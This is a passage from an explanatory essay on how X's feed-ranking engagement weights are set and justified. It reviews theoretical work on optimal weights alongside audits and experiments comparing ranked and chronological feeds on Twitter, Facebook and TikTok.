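X has explained why rare actions need large weights, but not why each weight has its particular value. Neither Antipov nor *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports a reason for giving a copied link 20 points rather than 10, or for penalizing a mute more than a block. X may penalize mutes more because people mute less often than they block. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* suggests that copying a link earns more than a like because it takes more effort, but presents this as a guess.

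The company has been more open about the relationships it wants to encourage. When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight on their original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced a boost for such pairs a month before the August release. Ammon News' *X just tweaked its algorithm to make it more friendly, less battleground* (2026) quotes his explanation that the algorithm had been missing information about mutual follows, which made replies feel "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". This boost may be the extra 15 points, but the article doesn't give a number.

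Bier named a problem in public discussion and a change intended to reduce it. His statement is the clearest stated link between such a goal and X's ranking, but it doesn't explain why the bonus is 15. X also gave a reason for a filter that limits some posts during Brazil's 2026 elections, quoting the relevant law beside the code. It gave no comparable explanation for the successive increases in the "not interested" penalty.

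### What outsiders can and cannot check

Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said the company wanted outsiders to audit and criticise the code. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which reproduces part of a TechCrunch report, adds that X would consider changes proposed by the public. Researchers had dismissed the January release as far too incomplete for outside scrutiny. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that it gave a "pretense" of transparency because nobody could use it for an audit.

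X addressed part of that criticism in August, when it published the weights it had withheld, its filters, and the code it uses to train and run the prediction model. Coleman said people could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. This was an improvement on January, when Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz complained to Engadget that researchers had the code but not the model needed to run it.

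Lazzaroni was less accurate about what had changed since 2023. Twitter's final ranking already used predictions that year, but he said that the old system had scored posts by counting their likes and replies and that predictions were new. The larger change is that the new model learns on its own which patterns in a user's history to use, which makes its predictions harder to explain.

The objection about data still holds. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University told Engadget that he wanted to see what X had trained its model on, since biased data could produce a biased model whatever the code. X supplied artificial data and smaller versions of the system for experiments. These let a programmer see how the ranking works, but not which real posts it favours. Narayanan thought this limit was unavoidable, because releasing a model trained on users' behaviour could violate their privacy.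 He also argued that data matters more than code, since two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, tested how much a careful reader could learn from the 2025 version of X's older repository, which has about 615,000 lines of code. Starting from the finished feed, they traced each decision back through the software until they found its source or reached something X had not released. They found 13 such gaps, including missing models, lists and settings. The parts that filtered and ranked posts were among the hardest to inspect, and X's use of Grok had made this worse.

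Their audit doesn't cover the August 2026 release, which filled some of the gaps they describe. The labels for posts that fish for replies still raise the same concern about Grok. Anyone can read the reply weight of 5, but if Grok decides which replies get that weight, much of the value judgement lies in how it recognises those posts.

Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to settings in old code that the 2025 system no longer used. A less careful reader might have taken them for live parts of the feed. Published weights can also go out of date. Social Media Today found the 2023 values of 75, 13.5 and 12 still listed in later X documentation. Even current published code may differ from what X runs, and outsiders cannot compare the two. Several commenters on Slashdot raised this doubt within days of the August release.

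The published formula lets researchers test what different weights might do. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system and ran it in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election. They wanted to know why posts linking to unreliable sources spread so well. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33 percent of engagement for posts linking to unreliable sources and 46 percent for posts linking to reliable ones.

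Li and Gao found that changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of unreliable sources, and sometimes increased it. Under a weighted sum, enough predicted likes and retweets can always make up for a lack of replies. In the simulation, it worked better to hold back any post until the model predicted enough replies and quotes, which Li and Gao treat as signs of thought. That assumption is open to question, because a study described in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* found that people often reply to posts at odds with their own values.

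Li and Gao call the value of each predicted reaction "a judgment made by the platform". X's release lets anyone see the resulting numbers and try others in a simulation. X has not published the results of its own live tests with the weights, though they would show what it gained or gave up by choosing 5 points for a reply.

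## What theory says the weights should be

X would have to say what its weights are for before it could justify giving a reply 5 points and a copied link 20. Milli, Pierson and Garg found little formal research on the question. They assumed that the aim is to show people the items they value most, and worked out which weights do that best.

### Two producers and one user

The model has one user and two producers, who each offer one item. The user values one item more than the other, where value means how the user would judge an item on reflection rather than in the moment. The platform can't observe value, so it predicts several behaviours, such as clicks and likes, and shows the item with the higher weighted sum of predictions first.

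Each prediction has four parts:

prediction = value + bias + noise + effort

Bias is how far a behaviour departs from value for a particular item, as when a photograph of a car crash draws more clicks than its value explains. Noise is the error from training a model on limited data. Effort is anything a producer does to provoke the behaviour without improving the item, such as writing a clickbait title.

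A behaviour's value-faithfulness is the expected gap between its predictions for the better item and the worse one, leaving aside producers' efforts to manipulate it. A like, for example, is more faithful than a click. Variance measures how noisy the predictions are. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for producers to manipulate the behaviour. The user's utility is the probability that the better item comes first.

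### Faithfulness divided by variance

If producers make no effort to manipulate the ranking, the best weights for the user follow a simple rule:

best weight ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance

The platform orders two items correctly when the better one has the higher score. The average gap between their scores is the sum of each behaviour's weight times its faithfulness. Noise makes the actual gap vary around that average, with a variance equal to twice the sum of each behaviour's squared weight times its variance. The chance of a correct order depends only on the average gap divided by the gap's standard deviation. Extra weight on a behaviour widens the average gap at a steady rate, but adds variance at a rate that rises with the weight already there. The weights are best when a small increase in any of them adds the same gap per unit of added variance, which happens when each weight is proportional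 to the behaviour's faithfulness divided by its variance.

Suppose a like has a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 1, while a love reaction has a faithfulness of 0.8 and a variance of 4. The ratios are 0.4 and 0.2, so the like should get twice the weight of the love, although the love is twice as faithful. The model's formula gives these chances of a correct order:

| Weight on a like | Weight on a love | Chance that the better item comes first |
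|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 65.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 64.8% |
| 1 | 2 | 63.4% |
| 1 | 5 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 0 | 61.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 61.1% |

Weighting by faithfulness alone (1 and 2) does worse than treating the two reactions equally, and Facebook's old ratio of 1 to 5 is only slightly better than ignoring likes, though the differences are small. If engineers instead improved the predictions of love reactions until their variance fell from 4 to 1, the best achievable chance would rise to about 74 percent. The best weights would also reverse, with a love worth two likes, so the weights should change whenever the prediction models do.

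The rule can also be used to assess Twitter's original aim of having each kind of action contribute about equally, which gives a reply ten times the weight of a like if replies are ten times rarer. Suppose users like 10 percent of posts and reply to 1 percent, and the better of two items has a like probability 0.04 higher and a reply probability 0.004 higher than the worse one. If the platform estimates both probabilities by counting reactions over the same number of views, the variance for replies is also about a tenth of that for likes. The ratio of difference to variance is then nearly the same for both actions, so their weights should be nearly equal. Under these assumptions, rarity alone doesn't justify a large weight. A rare action should get one if it distinguishes good items from bad ones unusually well for how often it occurs. Real prediction models do more than count, so their errors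 may follow a different pattern.

### Why gaming cancels out for the user

When producers try to manipulate the ranking, each puts effort into a behaviour in proportion to its weight divided by how hard it is to manipulate. If likes have a weight of 2, loves have a weight of 1, and loves are four times as hard to manipulate, each producer would put eight times as much effort into likes as into loves.

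Raising a score is equally hard for both producers, and an extra point improves their chances equally, so they make the same effort. Their scores rise by the same amount and their order doesn't change. The best weights for the user therefore stay the same, however easy a behaviour is to manipulate.

The producers still spend the effort, and neither gains from it. The best weights for them make manipulation least worthwhile, so they favour behaviours that are hard to fake. These weights have no simple formula, partly because producers waste the most effort at some intermediate level of noise. If predictions are very noisy, the ranking is nearly random and manipulation is pointless. If they are very precise, a little manipulation rarely changes the order, so producers again have little reason to try.

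The result for users depends on the assumption that producers' effort doesn't change the item itself. In the model, a clickbait title makes an article neither better nor worse, and the user cares only about which article comes first. Milli, Pierson and Garg acknowledge that the result would fail if effort made items better. It would also fail if the producer of the worse item could manipulate the ranking more easily, since the two producers' efforts would no longer be equal.

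*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, creators can put effort into quality, which users enjoy, or into tricks, which take less effort but which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but a user won't consume an item if the tricks outweigh the quality. Higher-quality items can therefore contain more tricks before users give up on them, and the model predicts that they will tend to. The paper finds the same pattern in Twitter data.

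In this model, ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than recommending items at random, because competition for engagement encourages creators to add as many tricks as users will tolerate, while random recommendation gives them no reason to add any. Once creators have adapted, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. A platform usually can't observe quality directly, so ranking by quality is a benchmark rather than something engineers could implement. Still, the result shows how much a model's conclusions depend on what it assumes creators' effort does. Peretti's complaint that his staff felt pressure to make bad content fits this model better than one in which gaming cancels out.

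### The test on Facebook links

Milli, Pierson and Garg tried their rule on a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, with counts of likes, loves, hahas, wows, sad reactions and angry reactions. The ranking test used only links from 2017 with at least 100,000 views in a month, which are far fewer but account for 90 percent of views.

To apply the rule they needed a measure of value. They assumed that a love reaction was worth one unit, and that every other reaction was worth its correlation with love. They then compared three sets of weights:

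- Facebook's own, with 1 for a like and 5 for each of the other reactions.
- Weights based on faithfulness alone.
- Weights based on faithfulness divided by variance.

They calculated the second and third sets from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links.

Dividing by variance gave the best results on every measure. The top links had more total value, included less misinformation according to Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from websites that experts rated more highly. The paper shows these results in charts and gives no effect sizes in its text.

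Using faithfulness alone put the most weight on loves and likes. Dividing by variance moved weight from likes to wows, probably because likes are so common that their estimated rates vary more in absolute terms. The shift to wows makes the fall in misinformation a little surprising, since Facebook's data scientists later found that wow reactions were more common on misinformation.

The weak point is the definition of value. If love reactions are assumed to be worth the most, weights built around them will almost inevitably produce more "value" than Facebook's, which treated love and anger alike. People who are glad to have read a report on a famine are unlikely to give it a love reaction, so the report would have little value by this measure. The paper calls its definition illustrative and suggests that a platform could use surveys instead.

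Two of the findings depend less on the definition of value. Weights based on faithfulness alone follow that definition almost exactly, yet they performed worse than weights that also accounted for noise, which supports the theorem's main point. The results for misinformation and website quality come from fact-checkers and experts, not from love reactions. But no user saw the new rankings. The test reordered links that had already become popular under Facebook's existing system, and it estimated reaction rates from the same month it was ranking, which a live feed could not do.

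The theorem's rule also works less well when content is more varied. In a simulation with many items, Milli, Pierson and Garg gave clicks an average faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 0.1, and recommendations an average of 3 and a variance of 2, so the rule gives clicks more than six times the weight of recommendations. The rule came close to the best weights when all the valuable items behaved alike, but not when some of them attracted hardly any clicks, because a ranking that relies mostly on clicks buries those items. Valuable items on a real platform, such as a good joke and a good obituary, probably differ at least as much as those in the simulation.

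### Inferring value from one trusted signal

Using love as the yardstick was a simple version of a method that Milli, Belli and Hardt had developed for Twitter's notifications. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each notification, and chose one behaviour, the anchor, whose meaning they were willing to assume. Their anchor was pressing the "See less often" button, which they assumed nobody does on a notification they value.

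A platform can use one button to estimate how often every other behaviour indicates value. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose users who click on a notification they don't value press "See less often" one time in ten. If 1,000 clicks led to 35 presses, users didn't value about 350 of those notifications and did value the other 65 percent. If 1,000 replies led to only 7 presses, users didn't value about 70 and did value the other 93 percent. The platform could then rank notifications by their estimated probability of value instead of setting a weight for each behaviour by hand.

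The method also assumes that pressing the button doesn't affect the other behaviours in the model, and that a press means the same thing whatever the user did beforehand. The researchers had to estimate how often people click on notifications they don't value. They compared notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, assuming that none of the random ones had value and that half of the algorithm's choices did. They describe this as a rough estimate to use with care.

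They fitted three versions to three days of Twitter data. The simplest treated all behaviours as unrelated once value was known. The second accounted for actions that require others, such as replying to a tweet, which requires opening it first. The full version also accounted for people being more likely to press "See less often" after reading the tweet.

| Behaviour | Simplest version | Second version | Full version |
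|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking the notification | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watching a video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Clicking a link | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replying | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Staying more than 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |

Each number is the estimated probability that the user valued the notification, given that behaviour. The second version went wrong because people often need to read a tweet before deciding they don't want more like it. In the invented example, the press rate might be one in twenty across all unwanted notifications but one in ten after a click. Using the overall rate would then give an estimate of 700 unwanted notifications from 35 presses, and make a click look like evidence that the user didn't value the notification.

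The full version can also distinguish cases that a weighted sum can't. If someone opened the app from a notification on their phone's home screen and then stayed a long time, the estimated probability of value was 0.906. If they were already in the app and clicked the notification there, it was 0.641, because their long stay may have had nothing to do with the notification.

Milli, Belli and Hardt rejected the first two versions of their model because the results conflicted with their expectation that any behaviour except turning notifications off should make value more likely. That expectation is reasonable, but it would have made a model that treated replies as a bad sign look like a mistake. The version they accepted treats a reply as strong evidence of value, although people also reply out of anger.

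Choosing the anchor is also a judgement. The paper rejects Twitter's "favorite" button because people also pressed it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely. A love reaction on Facebook could have similar problems. The method reduces the number of judgements designers must make about behaviours, but they still need outside evidence for the ones that remain. For this, the paper recommends interviews, surveys and checks on whether users complain or leave.

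### When people act on impulse

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) raises the deeper problem that what people consume may not show what they want. A party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away, while a guest who finishes a bowl of salad would probably be happy to have it refilled. The host sees an empty bowl in both cases, and might wrongly conclude that the guest who ate the crisps wants more.

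Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective one, and counts only the reflective self's preferences as what the user wants. While scrolling, the reflective self wants another item with probability q after each one. The impulsive self carries on automatically with probability p, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Each wanted item brings a value v, and each item of either kind uses time that would have been worth W elsewhere. The expected results of a visit are:

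items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those viewed on impulse afterwards. If v is 2 and W is 1, four feeds might look like this:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More of what the user wants | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
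| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

An A/B test that measured only visit length would show the same doubling, from 5 items to 10, whether the user's benefit had doubled or vanished. If p rises past the point where the benefit vanishes, the reflective self expects a loss from every visit and stops coming. A platform that kept raising p to maximise engagement would therefore reduce the feed's value to the user to zero, and the user would then suddenly quit.

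The platform in this model wants only to make its users happy, so the problem does not depend on advertising or greed. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit to users if little of the content is hard to put down and all of it has similar value. They also show that engagement can mislead even when users are not acting on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos may keep people watching when one short video would have helped them more.

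Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell the two kinds of feed apart. A platform can survey people and check whether longer visits leave them more satisfied. It can add reminders to take a break, since people who leave as soon as they see one were probably scrolling on impulse. It can also check whether visitor numbers fall as visits get longer. In this model, people keep visiting as long as they gain anything at all, so YouTube's steady visitor numbers in 2012 don't show that people gained more.

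Impulse can undermine the anchor method too. Suppose 1,000 notifications each lead to a long stay, and users press "See less often" on 5 of them. If users press the button for one in ten unwanted notifications, 50 were unwanted and 95 percent had value. But if people absorbed in something they'll later regret press it only one time in a hundred, 500 were unwanted. The Twitter model rated a stay of more than 12 seconds as better evidence of value than a reply, and staying is the behaviour that impulse explains most easily.

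*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which people choose items partly because they are enriching and partly because they are tempting. A system that learns only from these choices can't reliably give people what enriches them. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026), by contrast, proves that an observer can recover a person's underlying preferences from choices alone, by comparing the person's choices between two options with their choices when a third is available. This works only if people decide the way the model describes. Feeds also rarely present choices this way, so a platform would probably have to run experiments to collect the data.

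Users might also correct the system themselves. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, considers someone who wants calm music while working but can't stop listening once a favourite singer comes on. If the singer holds this listener for 30 minutes and calm music for 10, an engagement-maximising system will keep offering the singer unless the listener refuses more than two times in three. Refusing means giving up music the listener enjoys, so it is worthwhile only for people who plan far enough ahead. Everyone else ends up with whatever maximises engagement. Shirali shows that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click with no direct benefit, makes it much easier for users to steer the system. This supports paying attention to buttons like "not interested", but it doesn't establish how large their weights should be.

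### What follows from a definition of value

Once a company has decided what it wants, mathematics can determine how to combine the predictions as well as how much each one counts. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026), a study of job recommendations, begins by defining the benefit to the job seeker. In the simplest case, the best score is the chance that the person applies, times the chance of being hired after applying, times the expected benefit of getting the job. A weighted sum could put an appealing job at the top of the list even if the person had no chance of getting it, whereas multiplying gives that job a score of zero.

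Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, applies similar reasoning to A/B tests at Netflix. A "north star" is the measure a company cares about most, such as whether subscribers stay, but most product changes affect it too little for an ordinary test to detect. Viewing time responds more clearly but is a proxy. Chou derives the best blend of the two, which gives more weight to measures that track the north star and less to noisy ones. With the settings from the paper's simulations, the proxy gets about 93 percent of the weight when each test group has 1,000 people and 21 percent when each has 10,000.

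Penalizing noisy measures can push a company towards whatever is easy to measure. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) examined 262 experiments on one platform whose north star was short-term profit. Only about a tenth of the variation in measured profit effects reflected real differences between the experiments, the lowest share among the study's 70 measures. The share for the typical alternative measure was about three-quarters. The paper suggests that this naturally results from choosing slow, important outcomes as north stars, but notes that other platforms may differ. Long-term satisfaction is also slow and important, so a company that sincerely wanted it, and did the statistics correctly, might still give most of the weight to clicks and minutes.

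Engineers still define value themselves or work without a definition. In *SurvEval* (2026), a system for evaluating ranked lists, people specify how important each kind of engagement is. *ACT* (2025) searches a grid of settings, discards any that would push chosen metrics past set limits, and takes the smallest weights that remain. People choose the metrics and limits, and the resulting weights stay within the company's limits but are not necessarily the best ones.

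The theorem doesn't determine whose value a company should measure. Facebook based its points for comments partly on what encouraged people to keep posting. Suppose faithfulness to the poster's value is 0.6 for comments and 0.2 for likes, while faithfulness to readers' value is 0.1 for comments and 0.4 for likes. With equal variances, a comment should count for three likes if the company measures value to posters, but a quarter of a like if it measures value to readers. Each set of weights is optimal for its own definition of value, and more data on comments and likes wouldn't show which definition to use. The same choice arises in Milli, Pierson and Garg's model, where the best weights for users differ from the best weights for producers.

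People who never see the post don't appear in the model. If a user values a video that encourages others to harass someone, it ranks highly under the theorem. A mathematician could add a term for the person being harassed, but someone would have to decide how much that person's suffering counts against the viewer's enjoyment.

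## What audits and experiments on live feeds found

Outside researchers have mainly used two methods to study how rankings affect real users, rather than the imagined users in models. An audit compares what a live feed shows with a baseline, usually a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. A field experiment randomly assigns people to different feeds and compares the people afterwards. Audits are good at measuring exposure, meaning which posts reach a user, but only an experiment can show whether exposure changes lasting attitudes, such as opinions on policy or feelings about the other party.

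### Twitter's ranked feed and a chronological one

In February 2023, a month before Twitter published its weights, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 US users. Their audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, used a browser extension to save the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, with the page covered so nobody could read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

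Participants then answered questions about all their tweets, roughly twenty per person, in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author was and how the tweet made them feel. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to an opposing party. Finally, for every tweet, they said whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

Comparing two feeds for the same person controls for whom that person follows. Someone who follows a dozen angry columnists will see angry posts in both feeds, so only the additional anger in the ranked feed counts as an effect of the ranking.

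| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to an opposing party | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the other party | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own party | +0.08 |
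| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how widely results vary, here within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.5 is medium, so the effect on authors' anger was much larger than the effect on how readers felt about the other party. The researchers got similar results when the language model GPT-4 judged the tweets instead.

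People liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The ranked feed therefore held people's attention longer while showing them political tweets they said they wanted less, a possibility described by Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive users.

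Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. They scored each tweet 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the participant wanted more like it, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter selected. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's selection, and the new ranking did not significantly change how participants felt about either side.

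Ranking by what people say they want may therefore give them a calmer feed that agrees with them more. Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers reduced this trade-off by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random. Hostility fell sharply, and readers didn't get more from their own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. A platform with thousands of candidates might find civil posts from the other party that people would be glad to see.

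### Who gained from the ranking

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to examine which accounts had gained from ranking. The sample leaned left, so the researchers matched 188 left-leaning participants with 188 right-leaning ones. Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these people and the ranked feeds of 179. Six news organisations, including the New York Times, the Associated Press and Fox News, were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but none was in the top ten for the ranked feeds.

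Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility than left-leaning ones, whichever party the reader supported. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified, and whether Musk had replied to it or retweeted it. They conclude that the ranking probably rewarded behaviour that was more common on the right, rather than political affiliation itself.

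If that is correct, it would show how a value decision could arise without anyone choosing it, since a weight on replies can help whichever side currently posts more provocative material. But the analysis found only correlations, from one fortnight, and Musk's choice of whom to reply to was hardly neutral. The statistical controls also explain the right's advantage, but readers still saw more of those accounts.

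The advantage may also predate Musk's ownership. Efstratiou and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Twitter staff and academics randomly assigned about two million users to chronological feeds and found that the ranked feed favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources.

TikTok gives its users less control over what they see, since almost everything in the For You feed comes from the recommender system. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with automated accounts that had first watched either Democratic or Republican content. They collected more than 280,000 recommendations over 27 weeks and found systematic asymmetries in the partisan content the two kinds of account received. Uneven political exposure is therefore not limited to X. But TikTok doesn't publish its weights, so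 the audit can't separate their influence from that of the prediction models or the supply of videos.

### X's feed and its users' stated values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with what users say matters to them in life. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 active US users of X, matched to national quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They scored each user's answers on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They also collected posts from each person's For You feed, which X ranks, and Following feed, which shows posts from accounts the person follows. A language model trained on human ratings then labelled the values in the posts.

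With these labels, the researchers could work out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed. They compared the order of those values with the user's own priorities using rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
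|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | about 0.30 | about 0.30 |
| Posts the ranking favoured | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but among those accounts' posts, the ranking tended to favour the ones that fitted their values less well. The average correlation was weak (−0.150) and much closer to zero for Republicans than for Democrats. The ranking favoured posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and held back posts about caring for others and being dependable.

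Epstein and colleagues think replies are the most likely explanation. Suppose a woman who cares about nature often replies to posts that mock environmentalists, arguing with the people who wrote them. The prediction model then gives the next such post a higher chance of a reply from her. In Twitter's 2023 formula, a reply counted as much as 27 likes, so a 2 percent chance of an angry reply would add as much to a post's score as a 54 percent chance of a like. She sees more mockery and replies to some of it, which gives the model more evidence that she will reply.

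The data fit this account but are sparse. The researchers recorded users' activity for only 24 hours after collecting the feeds and got 961 labelled actions from 149 people. They report that replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement, which would be about 65 replies if the figure refers to those actions. The negative correlation for Democrats' replies is also very close to zero. The researchers acknowledge that testing the mechanism would require a larger, causal study.

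In the paper, likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, and only replies did not. Stanford HAI, which helped fund the work, overstates this result in its article *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) by reporting that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

The party difference has at least two possible causes. Posts that did well across X tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, so Democrats may have seen more posts they disagreed with. Or Democrats may be more inclined than Republicans to reply to posts they dislike. Ziv Epstein told 404 Media that he didn't want to speculate about which. A preregistered replication, with its plan fixed in advance, again found a gap between the parties. The correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The evidence that X's ranking goes against users' values is therefore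 stronger for Democrats than for users in general.

X didn't respond to 404 Media, but Nikita Bier, whom the site calls X's former head of product, replied in a post. He confirmed that X had once favoured replies and wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor". He also said that in July 2026 X had given predicted replies a "15x boost" on posts by friends, and that this had reduced ragebait to about a tenth of its previous level. Such a boost could reduce ragebait without any cut to the reply weight for strangers' posts, because friends' posts would move above them in the ranking.

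Bier's statement is the most direct public evidence that the weight on a particular signal spread hostile posts on X, and he was in a position to see internal results. He also had an obvious reason to present the problem as solved. He didn't explain how X measured ragebait, and the code published that August doesn't clearly match his description, since its bonus for mutual follows multiplies the reply weight by four, not 15.

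### Facebook and Instagram without their usual ranking

The audits show that ranked feeds contain more hostility, but they don't show whether people become more hostile after months of reading them. Academics working with Meta tested this during the 2020 US election, and in 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues published two of the main experiments.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* tested a chronological feed on randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their engagement with the platforms. It had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Attitudes were measured between two weeks and three months after the experiment started.

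The other experiment, *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, removed reshared posts from people's feeds and detected no change in what they believed. This is consistent with the worries of Facebook's integrity staff, who had measured what spread through reshares rather than what readers came to think. A related experiment on the same platforms, on sources that share a user's politics, found no effect on polarisation.

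These results soon led to a dispute about the comparison group, the people who kept the ranked feed. Facebook had changed its ranking with emergency measures around the election, so this group wasn't seeing the ordinary feed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) argued that the measures had reduced misinformation in the group's feeds. Readers might then wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protected people from misinformation better than a chronological feed would.

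The objection is strongest against the findings on exposure, because the emergency measures were meant to reduce misinformation. It is weaker against the findings on attitudes, because although a milder ranking in the comparison group may have hidden an effect that the ordinary ranking would have had, nobody has shown that such an effect existed. Gauthier and colleagues also point out that in any outside study of a live feed, the company can change its ranking during the experiment without the researchers knowing.

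### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment without X's help in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to a feed for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

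About a quarter of the participants (1,206 people) had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of both switching the ranking on for this group and switching it off for the other 3,759. The Meta study had only tested switching it off.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the ranking on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
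| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Finds the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Negative towards Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

The figures are percentage points. All the effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. For example, 25.2 percent of people who moved to the ranked feed thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, answers shifted 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The change seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small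 to be sure.

Neither switch affected which party people supported or how warmly they felt about the two parties. The estimates were precise and very close to zero. A summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues can change within weeks, while deeper political identities may take much longer to change.

The asymmetry may come from the accounts people followed. Those who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, and would still have seen their posts in a chronological feed. The researchers checked what these people's chronological feeds would have contained, and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This could help explain the Meta result as well, because long-standing Facebook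 users had had years to follow accounts they found through the ranked feed.

Another explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were unusual. They were somewhat older and better educated, and used X more for news. Reweighting the sample to remove these differences didn't change the result, but the researchers couldn't rule out differences they hadn't measured, such as a stronger wish to stay in control. If such people respond differently to a ranked feed, the asymmetry is weaker evidence that algorithms have a lasting influence.

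The researchers also compared the first 100 posts in each feed for participants who installed a browser extension. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. News organisations supplied 11 percent of ranked posts and 27 percent of chronological ones, while political activists supplied 27 and 22 percent respectively. The share of conservative posts differed much less than the share from news organisations, at 17 percent of the ranked feed and 15 percent of the chronological one.

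None of the engagement weights Twitter published that spring refers to news organisations, activists or conservatives. The weights could still have favoured activists if their posts drew more replies, but the experiment can't show whether this happened. The ranked feed differs from the chronological one in other ways, such as including posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

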